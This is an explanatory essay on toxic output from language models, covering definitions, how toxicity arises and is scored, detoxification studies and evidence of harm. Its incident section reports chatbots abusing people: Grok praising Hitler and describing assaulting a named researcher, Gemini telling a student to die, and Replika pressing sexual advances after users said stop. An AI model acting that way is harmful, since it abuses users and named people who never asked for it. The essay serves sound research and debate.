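# Suppressing toxic language in language models: the case for, the case against, and the cost

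## What toxic language is, and where it can be reduced

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, much of it from the internet, where abuse is common. The models can therefore produce insults, slurs, threats and attacks on people for their race or religion, sometimes when nobody has asked for them. Researchers call such output toxic language. Suppression is any measure a developer takes, at any stage, to reduce it.

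People who disagree about whether suppression is worthwhile often conflate three questions: whether the output is harmful, whether suppression works, and whether its benefits outweigh the refused requests, the lost ability, and the blocked speech of people mistaken for abusers. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, a filter might work flawlessly against text that hurts nobody, or every remedy for a real harm might have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

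### The working definition and its neighbours

The usual definition of toxic language comes from Perspective API, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a comment between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used this wording to study language models, and Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, repeat it in their account of how developers clean training text. The definition will outlast Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested current models as replacements for the tool and had some of them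 rate comments under its definition.

The definition combines a manner (rude) with an effect (people leave), but either can occur without the other. Severe but reasoned criticism may well drive someone out of a discussion, yet *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) classes it as offensive but not necessarily toxic. Friends can also insult each other without anyone leaving. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, found no single agreed definition, and some proposals are much broader. The annotation rules in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), for instance, count profanity and pornographic language as toxic in themselves, though they exclude descriptions of violence in a news report. Two studies can therefore both report a "toxicity rate" but count different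 things.

The narrower sense of "toxic language", abuse of somebody, is the useful one here because the wider sense mixes problems that need different remedies. For example, "Nobody here can stand you, and your work is garbage" is toxic, but it is none of the other things people tend to confuse with toxicity.

Hate speech is the concept closest to toxic language. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that attacks people, or describes them in pejorative or discriminatory terms, because of an identity factor such as religion, ethnicity or gender. It also notes that international human rights law has no universal definition. The UN's concept excludes abuse of a government, however vile the wording. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) treats hate speech as one form of toxic language. That is mostly right, but hateful content can have a friendly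 tone, as in an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave. A user asks for a cheerful advertisement for a "fun and active" roommate that says no white people. OpenAI's rule against hateful content forbids this advertisement but allows the same one with "no parents" instead.

Profanity is defined by the words used. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of research on software developers' conversations, discusses a technical comment that contains the phrase "pain in the ass" but isn't aimed at anyone. Some guidelines would flag it, though many readers would take it as a grumble about a difficulty.

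Statistical bias is a pattern across many texts and may be invisible in any one of them. Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 95 times in 100, and "The surgeon said that" with "he" just as often. Every sentence is polite, and a reader would need to see a few hundred of them to notice the pattern.

Sexual content and dangerous information are easier to distinguish from abuse. A love scene between two consenting adults insults nobody, and OpenAI's rules cover erotica under a separate heading. Bomb-making instructions can be politely worded. Their harm comes from what a reader can do with them, while any harm from an insult comes from reading it.

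### Using a slur and mentioning one

Philosophers of language have long distinguished using a word from mentioning it. A person who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses it, while a neighbour who tells the police what was shouted mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to online abuse. One of its pairs sets the claim that Jews are born greedy beside a reply that repeats the same words but begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". In the pairs studied, the reply repeated on average more than three consecutive words of the statement it answered, and online writers often leave out the quotation marks that would signal a mention. Journalists, teachers, lawyers and people testifying about what someone said to them all need to mention hateful language.

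OpenAI's rules partly follow the distinction between using and mentioning toxic language. If a user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful, the model should supply one, labelled and criticised. Giving the same quotation with only a remark that the slogan was common in the 1930s breaks the rules. Mentioning toxic language is therefore not enough for OpenAI; the response must also criticise it. Fiction is hard to classify under any such scheme, because the character uses the slur but the author, in a sense, only shows someone using it.

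### How a model comes to continue a harmless sentence with abuse

Developers start by assembling a corpus, the text the model will learn from. They collect web pages, usually along with books and code, strip out menus and boilerplate, and discard duplicates. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and large when *p* is small. To reduce the penalty, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, and then repeats the process on more text. Reflection's *Beam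 Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 23.8 trillion tokens for this stage of one current model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion for another, followed by two much shorter stages on selected material and long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant.

The penalty does not depend on whether the next token is kind. Suppose that 3% of the passages in the corpus with a certain innocent opening go on to an insult. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives insults a probability of 3% at that point, so a well-trained model will do roughly that. A program generates text by drawing tokens according to the model's probabilities, so about 3 in 100 continuations will be abusive even though the model has predicted its corpus accurately. Over 25 continuations of the same opening, the chance of at least one insult is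 1 − 0.97²⁵, a little over half.

Gehman and colleagues named the effect toxic degeneration and measured it. They took 100,000 sentences from web text, cut each in half, and had several models continue the first halves. For 48% of the openings that Perspective rated as non-toxic, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher in 25 attempts. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with one continuation per opening and got about 4.2%. The two figures are roughly consistent, because even a small chance of a toxic continuation on each attempt adds up over 25 attempts.

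Both figures probably overstate what ordinary prompts would produce. Gehman and colleagues drew half of their sentences from those that Perspective rated as toxic, and by their own counts at least a third of the "non-toxic" openings must be first halves of such sentences, so the model was often completing a sentence that a person had already given a toxic ending. The effect does not depend on that selection, though, because even with no opening, each of the five models could be expected to score above 0.5 at least once in 100 attempts. GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on books, reached high scores in fewer attempts than GPT-2, so the web is not the only source of toxic language.

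After pretraining, developers post-train the base model, using data such as example answers and people's preferences between answers, until it behaves as an assistant. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, toxicity fell from 20% to under 3% on harmless prompts, but only from 99% to 63% on toxic ones. (These percentages are average Perspective scores, so they are not directly comparable with the rates above.) Post-training greatly reduced unprompted abuse, but did much less to stop the model from continuing in the tone of an abusive prompt.

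### Where developers can step in

Toxic language can first be reduced in the training data, by filtering that removes or rewrites toxic text before the model learns from it. Wang and colleagues place this step last in the usual order of cleaning, after quality filtering and deduplication. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the results of this filtering as often mixed.

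The other measures limit what a model writes once it has already learned from the corpus. In post-training, developers can reward civil answers over abusive ones. During decoding, when a program picks each token from the model's probabilities, they can make tokens that lead towards abuse less likely. Steering shifts the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, along a chosen direction while it writes. A guardrail is a separate classifier that checks the user's prompt or the model's output and blocks what it classifies as unsafe.

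### Five test cases

Arguments about toxic output go wrong when one side is thinking about a bullied child and the other about a censored novelist. These five cases cover both concerns.

| Case | Who asked for the abuse | Who reads it | Whom it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor: a tutoring bot calls a pupil stupid | Nobody | The pupil | The pupil |
| The novelist: a writer wants dialogue for a bigoted character | The writer | The writer, later the book's readers | A real group, through a character's mouth |
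| The roast: a user asks the model to mock him for fun | The user | The user | The user |
| The harasser: a user orders abuse to send to a named person | The user | The named person | The named person |
| The moderator: a moderator wants examples of slurs so as to detect them | The moderator | The moderator | Nobody; the slurs are mentions |

Only the tutor's abuse is unsolicited; in the other four cases, someone asked for the toxic language. That difference matters a great deal, but it is not enough to tell the cases apart, since the harasser asked too. The harasser differs from the man who wants a roast in asking for language that hurts someone else. The novelist and the moderator differ from both because neither means to insult a reader, though a slur in a published novel will reach people who did not ask for it.

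It may be impossible to tell these cases apart by their wording alone. "You're slower than a dial-up modem and half as useful" could come from the tutor, the roast or the harasser.

OpenAI's published rules settle some of these cases and leave others open. The rule against gratuitous abuse is a default that a user can lift, so the model should roast a short, balding computer science professor who asks for it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that such a request generally outranks the default, and the changes listed for the August 2026 revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects. A separate, fixed rule against demeaning protected groups requires the model to refuse a user who wants fresh taunts for a gay schoolmate. If the harasser's victim were merely short and balding, a refusal would have to rest on some other rule, such as the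 one against facilitating illicit behaviour, because explicit instructions override the abuse rule. The rules are also unclear about the novelist, because the exception for depicting hateful content lists critical, analytical and educational contexts but not fiction.

The cases also affect where to intervene, because each measure has different information available. A corpus filter runs before anyone types a request, so it cannot treat the moderator and the harasser differently. Post-training can teach the model to do so, at least when the prompt reveals what the user wants. A guardrail that checks only outputs has just the sentence about the modem to judge. Once the professor has his roast, no measure inside the model can stop him from changing the name and sending it to a colleague.

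## How toxicity is scored, and what the scores miss

Most published toxicity scores for language models are produced by another program. Comparing five models on 100,000 prompts, with 25 continuations of each, produces 12.5 million texts, far too many for people to read. For most of the past decade, the scoring program was Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter training text in 29. Claims about whether suppression works therefore depend heavily on what a Perspective score means.

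### From raters to a score

Jigsaw first paid crowd workers to read comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and rate each on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), at least ten workers judged each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Google's documentation, which ModsysML reproduces, puts the number of raters at three to ten. A comment's label is the fraction of raters who call it toxic, so if 6 out of 10 do, the label is 0.6.

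A neural network then learns to predict the label from the text alone. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version trained on 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed towards English. This version processes text byte by byte instead of word by word, which makes it harder to fool with misspelled insults.

The resulting score estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, not how bad the text is. "You are an idiot" scores high because nearly everybody would call it rude. A calm paragraph arguing that some ethnic group should not exist could score lower, though most people would think it far worse. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate, which a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. They also note that the public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely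 to drive someone away, while the workers' instructions let them mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.

Researchers disagree about whether a score is a probability. Gehman and colleagues treated it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, meaning that it had adjusted them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made this adjustment on a collection that was half toxic, and no real corpus looks like that. The objection matters a lot in practice. Suppose the scores are exactly right for the half-toxic collection, so that among texts scoring 0.9, toxic ones outnumber harmless ones by 9 to 1. In a collection where only 2% of texts are toxic, harmless texts are 49 times as common to begin with. The ratio at a score of 0.9 becomes 9 to 49, and the chance that such a text is toxic is about 16%. (This assumes that the toxic texts in the two collections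 are of similar kinds, and likewise the harmless ones.)

### Two measures of a model's toxicity

A model can continue the same prompt in many ways, so researchers sample several continuations and look at the worst. Gehman and colleagues introduced the two measures that became standard. Take *n* prompts and sample *k* continuations of each, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*. Then:

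- Expected maximum toxicity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ, the mean over prompts of the worst score.
- Toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5, that is, for which at least one continuation counts as toxic.

Here is an invented example with three prompts and *k* = 4.

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Worst score | At least one ≥ 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.90, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.90 | Yes |
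| B | 0.20, 0.05, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.45 | No |
| C | 0.04, 0.12, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.12 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.90 + 0.45 + 0.12)/3 = 0.49, and the toxicity probability is 1/3, or 0.33. Yet only one of the twelve continuations, about 8%, is toxic, and the average score is 0.21. Both measures depend on the most toxic of the *k* continuations for each prompt, so they rise as *k* grows.

The cut-off at 0.5 also makes toxicity probability sensitive to small changes in scores near 0.5. If the worst score for prompt B rose from 0.45 to 0.51, the expected maximum would rise only from 0.49 to 0.51, but the toxicity probability would double.

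### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues' collection of half-sentence prompts became the usual test for toxicity. They took the full sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale because a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic. Each model continued the prompts with up to 20 tokens per continuation.

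On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, had similar toxicity probabilities, 50% and 87%. Even a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia had a toxicity probability of 44% on non-toxic prompts.

For 327 prompts, every model produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9, including the versions of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues had tried to detoxify. Many of these prompts were already toxic, but some of the harmless ones ended with an opening quotation mark or words like "full of", which an expletive is fairly likely to follow.

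The team also compared Perspective with their own judgement and agreed with it on 88% of 100 sampled web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The drop is not surprising, because Jigsaw trained the tool on comments by people. The 20-token limit can also cause errors by cutting a word in half. If a text breaks off after the first three letters of "assembly", a classifier may score it as an obscenity.

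### What happened when people checked the scores

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) was an informative early check on these measures. The DeepMind team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large corpus of web pages, and tried three ways of making it less toxic.

For training-data filtering, they removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on what remained. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. For output filtering, they had the model generate up to four continuations and used the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. The third method, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), steers the model towards text that a small classifier predicts to be civil, while keeping the model's predictions close to the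 original ones.

| Version of the model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three combined | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The problem was nearly solved, according to Perspective's scores. Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version. These ratings confirmed that the interventions worked, and versions with lower Perspective scores generally received lower toxicity ratings from people too. So the automatic measure was a reasonable guide to large improvements.

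The toxicity score was unreliable for texts that still scored high after the interventions. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, the share that people considered toxic fell as the interventions grew stronger, and after the strongest ones most of the high scores were false alarms. One text that scored 0.90 described a Belgian-style ale with "a hint of spiciness", and another with the same score was about salmon farming. The evidence is thin for the three methods combined, since only three continuations scored that high. But the pattern fits the earlier arithmetic. If suppression reduces the toxic share of a model's output from 2% to 0.2%, the chance that a text scoring 0.9 is toxic falls from about 16% to under 2%, so a developer who keeps lowering the score at that point is mostly removing harmless text.

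The false alarms also often involved the word "gay", which appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most heavily filtered data. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged about a third to be toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

### What the filtered models lost

Welbl and colleagues also measured loss on ordinary text. Loss is the average of −log *p* per token, and it is higher when a model predicts the text less well. With filtering at 0.05, loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on the most toxic ones. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Raters noticed almost none of this decline, because the filtered model's sentences were just as grammatical and nearly as consistent with the prompt.

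Filtering raised the model's loss more on text associated with women and minority groups. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Among the four ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, even though the original model had predicted that text best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in the English more typical of white Americans, which the original model already predicted better.

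These results come from very aggressive filtering. Welbl and colleagues used a threshold as low as 0.05, while Google's documentation advises researchers who filter training data to use 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. A milder filter would remove much less text, so its effects may differ in size.

Loss can also understate the damage, though. Suppose an output filter accepts a text *x* with probability *c*(*x*), which is always at least some small number ε, and tries again after each rejection. The filtered model produces *x* with probability *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the overall acceptance rate. Since *Z* is at most 1 and *c*(*x*) is at least ε, this probability is at least ε*p*(*x*). Over a text of *n* tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most −(ln ε)/*n*. If a filter accepts texts about women with a probability of only one in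 a hundred million, and no other text with a lower probability, the rise for a text of 500 tokens is at most 18.4/500, or about 0.04, although the model has practically stopped writing about women. A large gap in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

Automatic scores may exaggerate how much a model's toxicity varies with the dialect of the prompt. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective gave the original model a toxicity probability of 0.72 after African-American English and 0.59 after white-aligned English. Human raters found samples of the continuations about equally toxic, with averages of 0.11 and 0.10. Each sample had only 100 continuations, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but much of the apparent gap probably came from the classifier.

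### Why raters disagree

Human ratings are a better standard than Perspective, but raters disagree. In Welbl and colleagues' study, agreement between raters was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One continuation was about a man struck and killed by a motorbike. Of its seven ratings, three were "not toxic", two were "toxic" and two were "not sure".

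Some of this disagreement comes from unclear instructions. The raters did not know whether to count as toxic neutral reports of war or crime, abuse quoted by someone who disagrees with it, satire, or rudeness towards Nazis. Better rules can settle these cases. Missing context is harder to supply, because the same paragraph can be an attack or a joke depending on what came before it, and a model's output may have no earlier conversation and no human author whose intentions a rater could consider.

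Other disagreements reflect who the raters are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics rated posts. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African-American English as toxic. Rewording the instructions is unlikely to remove a difference like this, because these raters disagree about what is objectionable.

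Toxicity ratings also vary with the rater's experience. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, with other factors held constant. Those who regularly saw others being targeted had about 0.78 times the odds, possibly because they had become used to it. If an otherwise similar person had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, the chances for these two groups would be about 41% and 25%. *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* found that ratings also varied with age, gender and political orientation, and with whether raters could see the surrounding conversation.

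A label of 0.6 shows that raters disagreed, but not who was on each side. If the six raters who objected belonged to the group under attack and the four who saw nothing wrong did not, the label would be the same as if the split had been random. Similarly, Hartmann and colleagues could not trace Perspective's biases to their source because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

Scores also vary between languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (*Toxic Bias*, 2023) found that a moderator using Perspective would act on about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. Non-English text can also score too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

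### Silent updates and the closure of Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which a moderator would want because slurs and coded insults change. But researchers couldn't choose which version to use, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. A developer could therefore have tested an old model in 2020 and a new one in 2023, and reported progress that came entirely from changes in the classifier.

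Using the same tool to filter the training data and test the result creates a further problem. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, a developer who filters with it removes that text, then gets a good score because the model seldom produces such text. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity across much of the field. Welbl and colleagues' training filter had the same weakness, and only human raters and separate tests of loss revealed the damage.

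Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective was never fit for the central role it came to play. That seems right for small differences between models and for scores near zero, but it is too harsh for large differences, where Welbl and colleagues' raters broadly agreed with the tool. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

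Perspective stops working after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers no direct help with moving to another. Nobody will then be able to score a new model on Perspective's scale or check an old result. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, so researchers can at least compare new classifiers with it on those texts.

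The replacements have their own problems. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public data, so it inherits much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Open-weight guardrails such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of toxicity into the prompt. This makes the definition explicit, but two studies can then use the same classifier and measure different things.

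### How toxic current models are

In the early 2020s, developers ran these tests on their own models. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper on one of its models, measures toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective. It reports that the toxicity of the model's output closely followed that of the prompt, and warns that even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data.

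Results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepMind's research model do not show how often the leading assistants of 2026 produce abuse, or whether their developers still publish such rates. The 2026 measurements of Llama 3.1 8B by Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu are more relevant, but that model is small and older. Its results differed greatly between harmless and toxic prompts, which suggests that a single average would be misleading.

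Running RealToxicityPrompts on a current assistant would not give a useful measure of its toxicity either. In the test, a model finishes someone else's sentence, while most users ask an assistant to answer a question or do a task. If the assistant is rarely abusive, most of its high scores may be false alarms, as they were for DeepMind's most heavily detoxified models. To get a useful figure, people would need to check the flagged outputs and separate abuse that users requested from unrequested abuse. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers whose version other researchers can look up and run again.

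## Whether toxic outputs harm anyone

A developer who has measured a model's toxicity accurately still needs a reason to lower it. The obvious reason is that toxic output hurts people. That argument has four premises:

1. People encounter toxic output from language models.
2. Abuse harms the people who read it or whom it targets.
3. The harm does not depend on a speaker's intention, so a program's text can cause it too.
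4. Suppressing toxic language reduces the harm.

If the premises are true of the same outputs, developers have a reason to suppress toxic language, though other reasons might outweigh it. If each premise is true only of different outputs, the argument fails. For example, nearly all the toxic output people encounter could be abuse they asked for and enjoyed, while the damage comes from text that no toxicity classifier would flag.

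### Who encounters toxic output

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the voice of a young American woman. Within hours, users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft withdrew it in about a day and apologised. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open-weight model on several years of posts from a 4chan board known for racist abuse, then let it post there. The bot, GPT-4chan, made tens of thousands of posts in a few days. Hugging Face, which hosted the model's files, blocked further downloads.

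Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had a much larger audience because it answers users publicly on X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". When other users asked, it also described breaking into a named policy researcher's home and raping him. A Turkish court restricted access to some of its posts for insulting the country's president. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed a change that for 16 hours had made the bot echo the tone of users' posts. The commercial consequences seem to have been slight, since less than a week later the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

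Users had provoked or requested much of this abuse, but most of the people who read it had not. A case from November 2024 is a clearer example of unsolicited abuse. A Michigan student using Google's Gemini for homework about ageing adults received a message calling him a waste of time and resources and telling him to die. He told CBS News the message had scared him for more than a day. Google called the response nonsensical and said it violated the company's policies.

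These incidents show that toxic output reaches people, but not how often, because journalists don't report the civil exchanges. They also provide little evidence about whether readers were harmed, because the public record usually covers only what the program wrote, who complained and what the company did next. The student's account of his fear is unusual because it describes how the output affected a reader.

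Researchers have looked more systematically at companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of the popular companion Replika had shared on Reddit. The harmful behaviour they found included verbal abuse, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 35,105 negative reviews of Replika in Google's app store and found 800 that described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. Some reviewers said it continued after they told it to stop, and many described feeling uncomfortable or violated.

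The 800 reviews are about 2.3% of the sample, but that doesn't show how common the experience is among all users, because people who write bad reviews are not typical. Neither are people who post their conversations on Reddit. Neither study compared users' wellbeing before and after the abuse, so neither can be used to estimate the size of the harm. Sexual advances are a different problem from insults, although a user who has refused them may find them just as hostile. The safest conclusion is that at least a few thousand people have encountered toxic output they did not ask for, and that the rate for current assistants is unknown.

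### What abuse does to readers and targets

Abuse can harm its targets directly or by changing how others treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* calls hate speech yelled at someone in the street "assaultive" and a Ku Klux Klan newsletter written by and for racists "propagandistic". The same text can be both, as when a post praising Hitler is propaganda to an admirer but closer to an assault for a Jewish user who scrolls past it.

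The largest body of evidence on direct harm concerns bullying. *Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* (John, Glendenning and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies of more than 150,000 people under 25. Compared with non-victims, victims of online bullying had 2.35 times the odds of self-harm and 2.57 times the odds of a suicide attempt. If 10% of young people who are not bullied online harm themselves, odds 2.35 times as high imply that about 21% of those who are bullied do.

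That is a large difference, but bullying may not have caused all of it. Depressed or isolated children may attract more bullies, and children whose classmates torment them online often have a bad time offline too. The bullying in these studies also tends to be repeated and to come from people the victim knows, unlike a single rude sentence from a homework program.

Saha, Chandrasekharan and De Choudhury tried to get better evidence of cause and effect in *Prevalence and Psychological Effects of Hateful Speech in Online College Communities* (2019). They analysed about 6 million comments from Reddit forums for 174 American colleges, and compared students who had been exposed to hateful comments with otherwise similar students who had not. The exposed students later expressed more stress in their own posts. Matching students this way accounts for differences that researchers can observe, such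 as how often someone posts, but not for unobserved ones.

Interviews describe the harm in more detail but don't show how common it is. Gelber and McNamara interviewed targets of racism in Australia and found that the harms were "often enduring and not ephemeral", as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other writers in the same literature describe people who change how they behave in public to avoid further abuse, and so take less part in ordinary life. Asking people only how they felt an hour after an insult would miss these effects.

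*Exposure to Hate Speech Increases Prejudice through Desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports evidence of indirect harm from two national surveys in Poland, with 1,007 and 682 respondents, and an experiment with 76 participants. In the surveys, people who encountered more hate speech were less disturbed by it, and those who were less disturbed were more prejudiced. In the experiment, participants who read many hateful comments then found such language less offensive and were more prejudiced against its targets than a control group. The experiment supports a causal reading of the surveys, but its sample was small and it could not show whether the effect lasts.

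Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. The link largely disappeared during local internet or Facebook outages, which are close to a natural experiment because they have nothing to do with a town's politics. The result concerns a whole social network, though, where angry people could also find and encourage each other.

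All of these studies concern text written by people, as does almost all the evidence that abuse is harmful. Applying this evidence to language models is therefore extrapolation.

Some evidence suggests that extrapolating from people to machines is reasonable for brief distress. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions in a Competitive Game* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019), 40 people played a strategy game 35 times against a robot that either praised or belittled them. Both groups improved with practice, but the belittled players scored worse. One participant disliked the robot's remarks but did not blame it, because someone had programmed it that way. *How low can you go?* (Zadro, Williams and Richardson, 2004) used an online ball-tossing game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Participants reported about the same loss of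 belonging and self-esteem whether they believed the other players were computers or humans. Being left out of a game isn't abuse, but it is a social slight, and believing that nobody intended it gave participants little protection.

Some of the harm that toxic language does between people probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. A threat frightens people mainly because somebody might carry it out, and a chatbot usually can't. A family can also learn something about their neighbours from a racist leaflet through the letterbox, but not from a chatbot's insult. However, a companion chatbot may be the only thing a lonely user talks to, and a child may trust a tutoring program more than a stranger on Reddit. The evidence suggests that isolated insults from a machine do real but mostly short-lived harm. Persistent abuse by a trusted program could be considerably worse, but the studies of companion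 users don't measure how much worse.

### Whether a program can perform an insult

These studies treat harm as an effect of abuse, but some philosophers hold that certain abuse is harmful in itself. If they are right, and if a program's output can count as this kind of abuse, the lack of studies on machine-written insults matters much less.

The idea depends on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between three things a speaker does with one sentence. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil, "You're too stupid for fractions." The locutionary act is uttering those words with their ordinary meaning. The illocutionary act is what the teacher does in saying them, which is to insult the pupil and perhaps rule him out of the harder class. The perlocutionary act is what the teacher brings about by saying them, such as making the pupil blush or stop doing his homework. Even if the pupil just shrugs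 and none of these effects occur, the teacher has still insulted him.

Rae Langton and Mary Kate McGowan, two philosophers of language, use this distinction to argue that hate speech can constitute harm as well as cause it. On this view, the act of saying something can itself rank a group as inferior or make discrimination against it seem legitimate. McGowan compares this to putting up a "Whites Only" sign at a hotel. The sign enacts a rule, so putting it up is an act of discrimination even on a night when no Black traveller comes by. McGowan prefers this approach partly because debates over what speech causes turn into weighing benefits against drawbacks, and often reach an impasse.

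The comparison works best when the speaker has authority. The hotel's owner can make a rule for the hotel, but a passer-by who chalks the same words on the wall cannot, however nasty the words. Most chatbots seem more like the passer-by. Tutoring programs are an exception, because a school that lets one grade work or choose the next exercise gives it some of a teacher's authority. If such a program insults a pupil as it places him in the slow group, it lowers his standing as well as hurting his feelings.

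A more general objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kukla among others, is that an illocutionary act is incomplete until an audience recognises it, so the act can't be cleanly separated from its effects. An order in a language nobody present understands, for example, is hardly an order. If this is right, constitutive harm also depends on readers, and appealing to it can't entirely replace evidence about them.

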